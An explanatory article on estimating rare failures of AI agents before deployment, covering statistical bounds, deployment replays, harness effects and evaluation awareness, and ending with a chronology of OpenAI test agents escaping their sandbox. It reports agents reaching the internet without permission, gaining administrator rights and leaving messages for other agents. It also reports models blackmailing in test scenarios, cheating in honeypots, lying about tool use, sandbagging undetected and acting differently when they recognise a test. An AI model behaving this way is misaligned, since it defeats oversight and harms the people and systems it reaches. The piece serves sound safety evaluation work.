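Before launch, the kitchenware shop's agent had to complete 500 test runs without disclosing another customer's data. An agent that passed could still have a disclosure rate of 0.6%, which is about two disclosures a week if it serves 50 customers a day.

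If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.30% to 0.47%. A team will usually fix the fault and run the same tests again. Even if the agent then passes every run, the team needs new test cases to bring the bound back to 0.30%, because it made the fix with the old ones in view.

Small differences in failure rates matter at this scale. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates total failures by multiplying a model's measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, and points out that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures. The estimate also depends on whether "failure" means only harmful answers or includes gibberish. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect events unseen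 during development to become prominent in live use, simply because people use these models so much.

### Two assumptions that agents violate

The 3/n bound assumes that the runs are independent and that the tests come from the same mix of situations as live use, but neither assumption holds for agents.

A suite of 1,000 runs often covers far fewer situations. Suppose the shop wrote 50 scenarios and ran each one 20 times. If the agent's success depends mostly on the scenario, the repeats add little, and the shop has closer to 50 independent tests. The bound for 50 tests is 5.8%, which at 100,000 uses a day means up to 5,800 failures instead of 300. The right figure lies between the two, depending on how much the agent's behaviour varies when it repeats a scenario.

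Failures in live use can also share a cause. If the payment tool starts returning an unfamiliar error message, the agent may misread it in every conversation until somebody notices. An agent that keeps notes between tasks can carry one mistake into many later tasks. The shop may then see few failures for three months and 200 in one afternoon, so a good start is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be if failures were independent.

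The second assumption is harder to satisfy. Real customers ask for things the testers didn't think of, and attackers choose their messages to cause a failure and try again when one doesn't work. The agent's own actions also partly determine the situations it faces, so if it opens a different file at step three than it did in the sandbox, everything after that may be new. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

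More runs help with the first problem but not with this one, which concerns the coverage and fidelity that Singh and colleagues require.

### Forecasting from near-failures

One way to learn more from a small test is to measure how close each case came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, does this using a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour when given that query. A query that gets a safe answer when tried once may still get a harmful one in one try out of a thousand.

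Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a test set of queries, for example 1,000.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular text.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
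5. Extend the line. Among n queries, the highest score should be near the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, so ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. Converting the score back gives the forecast probability, e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the riskiest query by the same factor.

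In an invented example, the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the riskiest has 0.1%. These stand for the worst query to expect among 100 and among 1,000. The value of −log p falls by a quarter between them, so it should fall by a quarter again at each further step. (The real method fits all ten of the highest scores, not two.)

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
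|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% (forecast) |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures. According to the forecast, a million queries are likely to include one that produces the behaviour in about one in twenty answers.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They compared forecasts made from small subsets of these queries with the results from much larger subsets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the set-ups.

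That is useful for deciding whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a million, but it is too rough for a launch decision that depends on distinguishing 0.1% from 0.3%. Some of the misses must have been very large, because the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. These errors mostly involved tiny probabilities. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did worse, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer feel safe.

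Jones and colleagues also tested choices closer to those an agent makes. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was for it to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the small test set had made the model favour the bad option, the forecast of the highest probability the model would give it was off by 0.14 on average. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect behaviour in more open-ended situations.

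The method would require many sandbox runs for a real agent. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a text directly from the model, without sampling. The shop can't do this for an agent's failure over 30 steps, so it would have to run each situation perhaps 100 times. With 1,000 situations, that means 100,000 runs. At least ten of the situations must also produce an occasional failure. If the agent never fails, the shop has no line to extend and must rely on 3/n again.

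The method assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same source. It corrects for the size of a test but can't account for the kinds of queries the test leaves out. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

Newer work tries to reduce the effort of estimating rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes a fine-tuned model's failures more common by reversing the change that fine-tuning made to its output scores. It then measures failures in the altered model and uses them to estimate the original rate. But it reports that safety evaluations of the most advanced models still rely on sampling runs, labelling each one and counting the failures.

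### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI addresses the mismatch between tests and live use by testing new models on real conversations, an idea it described in December 2025 as "production evaluations". In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported a larger study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

Researchers at OpenAI take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed details that could identify the user. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can compare the forecast rate of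 each kind of misbehaviour with the observed rate.

The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the rate for GPT-5.2, the model whose conversations were replayed.

| Misbehaviour | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
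| Claiming to have finished work | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The second row shows the method's best result. GPT-5.4 lied about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the replay predicted this increase almost exactly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

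The replays also predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the usual tests did in seven.

However, the replays did not clearly predict better than assuming that nothing would change, which takes much less work. For GPT-5.4, the replays were closer to the actual rates than GPT-5.2's old rates were in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the replays were closer in eight. Selecting those categories somewhat favours the replays, because the no-change forecast is wrong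 in all of them by definition, and a developer can't make the same selection before release. Still, the no-change forecast can never predict a new problem, and finding new problems is the main reason to run the test.

The forecasts in the table were also finished after the launch. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced it on 20 April after improving the simulation. The team didn't look at the observed rates until the next day, which is a reasonable safeguard. But the original forecasts, the only ones that could have informed the launch, did not beat OpenAI's usual tests by a statistically significant margin.

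### What a replay leaves out

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation and then acts as though it had searched for the answer. The true rate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times the forecast.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, and without those the worst miss would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected. If so, the forecast failed because the test and live systems differed, even though the users' messages were real.

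A replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model or where the conversation would go after ten more exchanges. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from adding turns in early trials, but those trials were of chat, and an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones much more than later chat replies do.

The sample left out conversations with file attachments, conversations from business accounts and use of the coding agent Codex. Old conversations also contain no requests for features that don't exist yet. If OpenAI gives ChatGPT access to users' bank accounts next month, this month's conversations won't include what people will ask it to do with the money. Williams and colleagues say their results should not be read as evidence of robustness to that kind of step change.

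The tests also cannot reliably detect rare failures. For GPT-5.4, the researchers replayed or examined enough traffic to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, or about one in 35,000. The 3/n rule would give a lower threshold, but they wanted at least ten examples of a behaviour before relying on their automated audit to find it. A billion replies could contain almost 29,000 cases of a behaviour just below the threshold. They give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a sample of one million would probably miss.

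Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This is encouraging for a company like the kitchenware shop, because even old and imperfectly matched conversations had some predictive value. The shop could replay last year's support emails before inventing any test customers.

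### Replaying an agent's work

An agent is much harder to replay than a chatbot because its next step depends on what its tools return. An unreleased agent with real tools can do real damage during the test, so testers who want to avoid that risk have to simulate the tools.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools. They replayed about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex when it ran on GPT-5.4, this time using its successor, GPT-5.5. The imitating model had access to a record of the original run and to past responses from the same tools. It could also safely run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the original run, and it could read from network services but not change them.

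They then showed another model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulation, it mistakenly picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. With all the extra information, it did so 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, it also misbehaved at rates close to those in real use.

This is good evidence that simulated tools can look real, at least to a model. It is weaker evidence that the forecasts are right, because Williams and colleagues report predictions for GPT-5.5 without comparing them with what GPT-5.5 later did. The tasks also came from staff at an AI company, and the team used only those for which it had the complete code. They don't test how an agent handles a customer who types half a sentence and gets angry.

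OpenAI now uses such replays before releases. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the observations about GPT-5.6 came from them. Before release, OpenAI found that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, for instance by taking actions nobody asked for. It released the model anyway, noting that the absolute rates were low. A forecast can show that a new agent is worse than the old one, but the company still has to decide how much worse is acceptable, preferably before it sees the result.

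The simulation for GPT-6 Astra covered more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that fall may be a measurement effect, because graders often rely on a model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it acts, to recognise deception. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things there, but the card doesn't establish how much of the fall this explains.

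Under the 3/n rule, a kind of failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur in up to one in 18,000. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a similar caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### How the harness and the question change the score

The results of a safety test also depend on how the testers ask the questions and on the harness around the model. Gringras (2026) measured both effects in *Safety Under Scaffolding* ("scaffold" is another word for a harness). Gringras tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The questions came from four sets of safety tests, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered them directly and through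 three harnesses, which produced 60,112 scored answers in total.

In the first harness, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the second, another copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it. Each harness lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, from 75.9%. Gringras had decided in advance to treat results within two points of each other as equivalent.

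The third harness, map-reduce, lowered the share by 7.3 points, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. It splits a question into smaller ones, sends each to a separate copy of the model and combines the results. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the copies weren't answering the question in the test. When Gringras put the options back, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of their losses. Llama 4 recovered nothing, so the missing options can't explain the whole drop.

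To test the effect of question format by itself, one experiment had five models answer 220 matched questions, once with options to choose from and once in their own words.

| Test | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, own words | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
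| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety tests, measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 points without any change to the model. Gringras calculated these differences before rounding. A 95% launch threshold on the bias test would have blocked GPT-5.2 in one format, where it scored 90.0%, and passed it in the other, where it scored 99.2%. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored best of the five models when they chose from options, and Opus 4.6 scored best when they wrote their own answers.

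These gaps don't mean that the models became safer when they wrote freely. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while another model judged the written ones, and a lenient judge could explain part of the difference. Gringras describes the gap as an effect of the whole measurement. This is still a problem for a company with a launch gate, because its own score also depends on both format and grading.

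ReAct and critic harnesses can still matter, because large effects in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. The critic raised the truthfulness score by 4.1 points, but it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 became much more sycophantic, losing 16.8 points, while Llama 4 gained 18.8 points on the same questions.

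The wording of the instructions inside a harness seems to matter more than the number of steps. In a further experiment, Gringras kept the number of steps fixed and varied only how forcefully the instructions told the model to check for bias. Mild instructions changed the bias score by less than four points. Forceful ones lowered every model's score, by 2.3 to 22 points, largely because the models began to answer "unknown" even when the passage contained the answer. A refund agent with an overzealous reviewer might likewise start refusing customers with valid paperwork.

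The study is a limited guide to agents because the models answered questions instead of acting on real systems, and they used no tools in about three-quarters of the ReAct runs. Gringras also built the experiment mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, though the result for map-reduce held when he left that model out.

He advises against basing a launch decision on a single combined safety score, because he estimates that its reliability could be anywhere from useless to very good. He recommends testing each model in the exact configuration that people will use. For the shop, this includes seemingly harmless steps, such as a program that shortens long emails before the agent reads them. If the program cuts the sentence where a customer says the order belongs to somebody else, the agent will handle a different case from the one it passed in the sandbox.

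## Agents that recognise when they are being tested

Even a realistic simulated shop can mislead testers if the agent recognises the simulation and behaves better because of it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" to mean both a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and its stated belief that it is being tested.

Security researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. Analysts run suspicious programs in a sandbox to see what they do, so malware writers began to write programs that check for signs of a sandbox. If such a program finds any, it crashes, stalls or imitates harmless software, and it attacks only on a real victim's computer. Analysts responded with more realistic sandboxes and malware writers with subtler checks, and neither side has won.

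*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of AI agents could fail in the same way. An agent with tools can read files and observe how its environment responds, which may reveal whether its actions have real consequences. The paper doesn't claim that agents are malware, which people design to deceive. An agent might only have learned in training to take extra care with tasks that resemble exams. Either way, a clean record in the sandbox would reveal little about how the agent behaves in live use. The paper draws on experience with malware and contains no experiments, so its argument depends on other researchers' measurements.

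Whether the comparison fits depends on whether models can tell tests from real use, and whether they act differently when they do. Much of the published data instead records how often a model writes that it is in a test, because that is easiest to count.

### Telling tests from real use

In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of AI conversations from both tests and real use, and asked which were which. Leading models did well above chance. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), using 500 chat conversations and 37 publicly downloadable models. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. Of the 37 models, 24 beat chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with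 0.819 for people in the original study.

Many tests look like exams, so a model can do well at this largely by recognising the format. Nayan and colleagues therefore used another 5,733 prompts in which some real requests look like exam questions and some test questions look like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. The score of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, because it had been treating almost anything in exam format as a test.

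This suggests the ability is shallow, at least in small models, but a shallow cue is enough to spoil the tests if they all share it. If all the customers in the kitchenware shop's sandbox write in complete sentences and give their order number first, an agent can tell them from real customers by that pattern alone.

### Recognition that leaves no trace in the text

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a second model read the chain of thought and flag any remark about being in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for two Anthropic models that suggest this method can be badly misleading. When the Institute asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate of unprompted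 remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only those remarks would have made the problem seem to have nearly disappeared.

Asking the question may have prompted the suspicion, though, so 45.5% isn't necessarily the share of tests that Opus 4.6 recognised while working. Researchers can avoid asking by using probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested probes on six open models. In all six, a probe could separate test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it was aware of being tested. The probe's reading for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test (correlation below 0.19 in every model).

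It is hard to know whether such a probe works, because nobody knows which prompts a model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this by training the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a well-known general-knowledge exam, and in 14.8% of answers to real users' prompts. None of the ten probes and two other kinds of detector they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's activations.

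However, their model is a poor guide to whether agents recognise tests. In a test of whether an agent would turn against its employer, the symbol appeared in 0.2% of runs, and in only 0.4% when the instructions stated that this was an evaluation. The training had evidently not carried over to that kind of task, so the low rate is not evidence that agents fail to recognise such tests.

### What happens when a model recognises a test

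In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on "agentic misalignment", in which models handled email for an invented company and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail far more often in runs where it wrote that the situation was real than in runs where it wrote that it was being tested. The experimenters did not control what the model believed, so this difference does not prove that the belief changed its behaviour. More careful reasoning in some runs may have led the model both to notice the artificial set-up and to reject blackmail.

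Anthropic later expanded the scenarios to include attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, then withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the system card, quoted by Willison (2025), the company explains that the model often wrote that it was in a test. Because the suite consisted of many variants of three stories, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the test in runs where it didn't mention one. Withholding the results was sensible, since readers could easily have mistaken a low rate of blackmail for good news. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

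A better experiment keeps the task the same and changes only what testers tell the model about it. Nayan and colleagues tested 35 open models this way on 200 harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. When the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, compliance fell to 13.2%. When it added that the situation was real, compliance fell further, to 12.2%. If these models behaved well only for graders, telling them the situation was real should have raised compliance. Both statements may simply have made the request sound more serious.

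Donnelly and colleagues review other studies with conflicting results. One group found that adding or removing remarks about being in a test had at most small effects on open models' answers. Another found that similar edits changed how often models took covert actions. A third adjusted models' internal activations and found that the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models.

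*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable live use. All six behaved worse in the tests, the reverse of what the malware comparison predicts. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted the rate substantially in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and live use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

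OpenAI had earlier described how a model can make such a mistake. The model correctly recognises a safety test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience. Similarly, a refund agent that mistook a fraud test for a customer service test might pay the fraudster. A model can also behave worse because it mistakes real systems for a simulation, as happened when Anthropic ran tests on a network that someone had left open by mistake.

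A model that recognises a test of its abilities can score higher or lower as a result. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, in a test of finding obscure facts online, the model sometimes worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A model could also hide an ability on purpose, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to underperform in tests without detection. It was acting under instruction, so the result doesn't show whether it tends to do this unprompted.

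### Newer models

Newer models may be more sensitive to being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's current flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, in a honeypot, a test that offers a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

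Of recent findings, this comes closest to the behaviour that the malware comparison predicts, since the testers changed only one line. But it comes from a couple of days' work on one honeypot, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The line also mentions what the benchmark measures, so it may have worked by revealing the purpose of the test, as in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. In a separate task with exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 still cheated, and peralice found that it lied and overclaimed about as much overall as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. A better honeypot score may therefore be weak evidence of honesty elsewhere.

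System cards now include figures on this subject, but the figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on testing significantly more than earlier models did, with "only modest behavioral effects". For the more capable Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audits. A judge then scored how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached the threshold of 6 out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

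cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how the model's choices changed, or by how much. That is a fair complaint. If recognition made the model refuse harmful requests in those transcripts, the audit overstates its safety, and if it made the model play along with an obvious fiction, the audit understates it. Anthropic could find out by running the same scenarios with and without the cues and publishing both rates. The 43% also depends on reading the model's internal state correctly, which Donnelly and colleagues' detectors could not do reliably in a much simpler case.

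### When good conduct fails to separate two policies

Suppose one version of the refund agent never reveals another customer's order, while a second sometimes does, but only when it doesn't detect a test. If the second version detects every test, the two will produce identical records in the sandbox, however many tests are run.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, builds a general argument on this case. He calls the setting, test or live use, the regime, and any information that gives it away regime leakage. An agent can only behave differently in the two settings if something it observes differs between them. The amount of leakage therefore limits how far its behaviour can diverge:

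gap ≤ B × √(2I)

The gap is the difference in average harm between tests and live use, B is the greatest harm one action can do, and I is the mutual information between the setting and what the agent observes. Mutual information here measures how much the agent's observations reveal about which setting it is in, and it is zero if the two look identical. The formula also requires an action to count as equally harmful in both settings, so the gap reflects differences in how the agent acts, not in how much damage the same action does.

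For a failure rate, B is 1. If tests and real cases are equally common, and some cue lets the agent guess which one it is in correctly 60% of the time, then I is about 0.02 (in natural units) and the gap can be as large as 20 percentage points. For example, an agent that misbehaves whenever it guesses "real" does so in 60% of real cases and 40% of tests. So even a weak cue permits a large gap. Once I reaches 0.5, which takes a guess that is right about 95% of the time, the formula allows a gap of 100 points, the largest possible, and therefore rules nothing out.

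The formula gives only an upper limit, because an agent can recognise every test without changing its behaviour. Santos-Grueiro explicitly assumes a worst-case agent and concludes that no finite amount of good conduct can rule out every policy that behaves well only in tests. That is correct, but the agents that good conduct can't rule out have to be very good at recognising tests. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20% of the cases it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. The table shows how many clean test runs would rule out such an agent with 95% confidence.

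| Share of tests the agent recognises | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14 |
| 50% | 29 |
| 90% | 149 |
| 99% | about 1,500 |
| 100% | no number is enough |

An agent that recognises 90% of tests would therefore still reveal its real behaviour in an ordinary test suite. But the table assumes that the agent misses tests at random. If it always recognises the same scenarios, only new scenarios that look different will help.

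OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra illustrate the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authority, informed by an incident in which OpenAI's agents reached the company Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions a similar honeypot test. That test used very hard capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and OpenAI added a second flag to the surrounding harness as bait. Astra never went for the second flag, but in about half of the runs it wrote about how it would be graded, and the post argues that it probably recognised the set-up.

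The runs without such remarks were clean too, but the figures for Opus 4.6 make it unsafe to assume that Astra hadn't recognised the test in those runs, which weakens them as evidence. On the other hand, a model that writes about grading may be thinking only of its score on a puzzle, unaware that anyone is testing its restraint. The result shows that Astra behaves better than Sol in this situation, but not how much of the improvement would remain in a situation that looked real. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results can establish.

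A more relaxed view is that models recognise tests mainly because the tests are unrealistic, and that this recognition does little harm. Nayan and colleagues' format results support the first claim, as does the Haiku suite, with its three exotic stories. Hsu and Arnesen's findings partly support the second, because merely announcing a test had no significant effect. I is also large whenever live customers ask for different things from simulated ones, which is an ordinary coverage problem that can occur without a scheming agent. The relaxed view is probably right about most models tested before late 2026, but the honeypot result for Fable 5.2 is a reason not to assume it holds for the next model. If recognising tests didn't change an old model's behaviour, a company can't use that as evidence about a new one.

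### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. The best-measured example is OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks, where a model asked which of two runs was real did no better than guessing. Rewording artificial tests helps less. When Nayan and colleagues had a model paraphrase questions about whether developers were overseeing a conversation, 13 of 36 models became significantly worse at answering them. Accuracy fell by an average of only five percentage points, and some models improved.

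Aonzo and colleagues recommend running the same tasks in several harnesses, with different tools, logging and response times, and reporting the worst result, because an average would hide an agent that behaves badly in only one harness. They also suggest monitoring for agents that inspect their environment unusually closely, and shadow runs, in which the agent uses realistic versions of the live tools while the system holds back any irreversible action. They would repeat the attack tests at unpredictable times after launch. These ideas are sensible and come from a field with long experience, but the article contains no measurements of how well any of them works on AI agents.

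The shop could run unannounced tests cheaply with mystery shoppers. Each week, staff could place five fake fraud attempts among the 350 or so real conversations, with any refund going to the shop's own card. The tests would use the live agent, harness and payment tool, so only the shopper's messages could give them away. After a year without a failure, the shop would have 260 clean tests and an upper bound of about 1.2% on the agent's failure rate against that kind of fraud. This bound is weak, but it comes from the system that customers use. The shop would have to vary the attempts, or the agent might recognise them from its notes on earlier conversations.

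Developers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its ability to recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. The result is promising, but they had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for.

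Santos-Grueiro tried to remove the information during training. He gave two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, three bad habits that each depended on a cue, such as writing insecure code when the prompt mentioned a particular year. He then penalised the models whenever a probe could read the cue from their activations. The habit disappeared at some strength of penalty in five of the six combinations of model and habit, but the Qwen model never lost the habit triggered by the year. In the Llama model, all three habits came back at least once as the penalty increased. He also measured each habit with a single fixed prompt, and none of the cues was about testing. Developers are still far from being able to rely on this method before a launch.

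More recently, Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests filtering descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods out of the training data so that models learn less about them. Cam admits that the argument so far rests on intuition, and experiments are still under way.

OpenAI has begun to track how its agents' behaviour differs between safety tests and live use, so it doesn't have to guess whether a model recognised a test. The shop can do the same by comparing its agent's behaviour in the sandbox and in a supervised release. The comparison needs enough live cases to be useful, and it comes too late to prevent a failure that would be unacceptable even once. For those failures, the shop needs hard limits such as the $100 refund cap.

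## OpenAI's 2026 tests that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox, which is supposed to be a hard limit, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a security test, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

Most of the evidence comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a review for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact anything that wasn't public. The terms also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI's staff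 responded, so the evidence on those subjects comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### The test and its sandbox

ExploitGym measures whether an agent can turn a software weakness into a working attack. Willison (2026) dates the paper that introduced it to 11 May. The benchmark has 898 capture-the-flag-style tasks. Each gives the agent a target program and a specific weakness, which it must use to obtain a hidden flag.

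OpenAI's released products have classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking. OpenAI switched them off for the test to find out the most its models could do and choose suitable safeguards before a release. With the classifiers on, a low score might only have shown that they worked. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it makes the model most dangerous during the test, when the sandbox has to prevent harm that the classifiers would otherwise block. OpenAI also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers get.

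Each agent ran in its own container, a sealed-off part of a computer, with no direct internet connection and no permitted way to contact the other agents. Because the agents needed to install software, OpenAI let them use an internal service that fetched software packages for them. All the agents shared this service, which was connected to the internet, so the sandbox was only as secure as the service.

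### Nine weeks of warnings

Agents had been misusing the package service since the spring, in training as well as in tests.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training needed files it couldn't reach, and tried to get internet access through the package service. It failed. |
| 12 May | Another agent used the service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
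| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and going online without permission. |
| 26 June | Agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the service. |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the test. The on-call team advised that it didn't need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the service. Staff found signs of a break-in and took it offline. |
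| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its security tests with a rebuilt service. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. |
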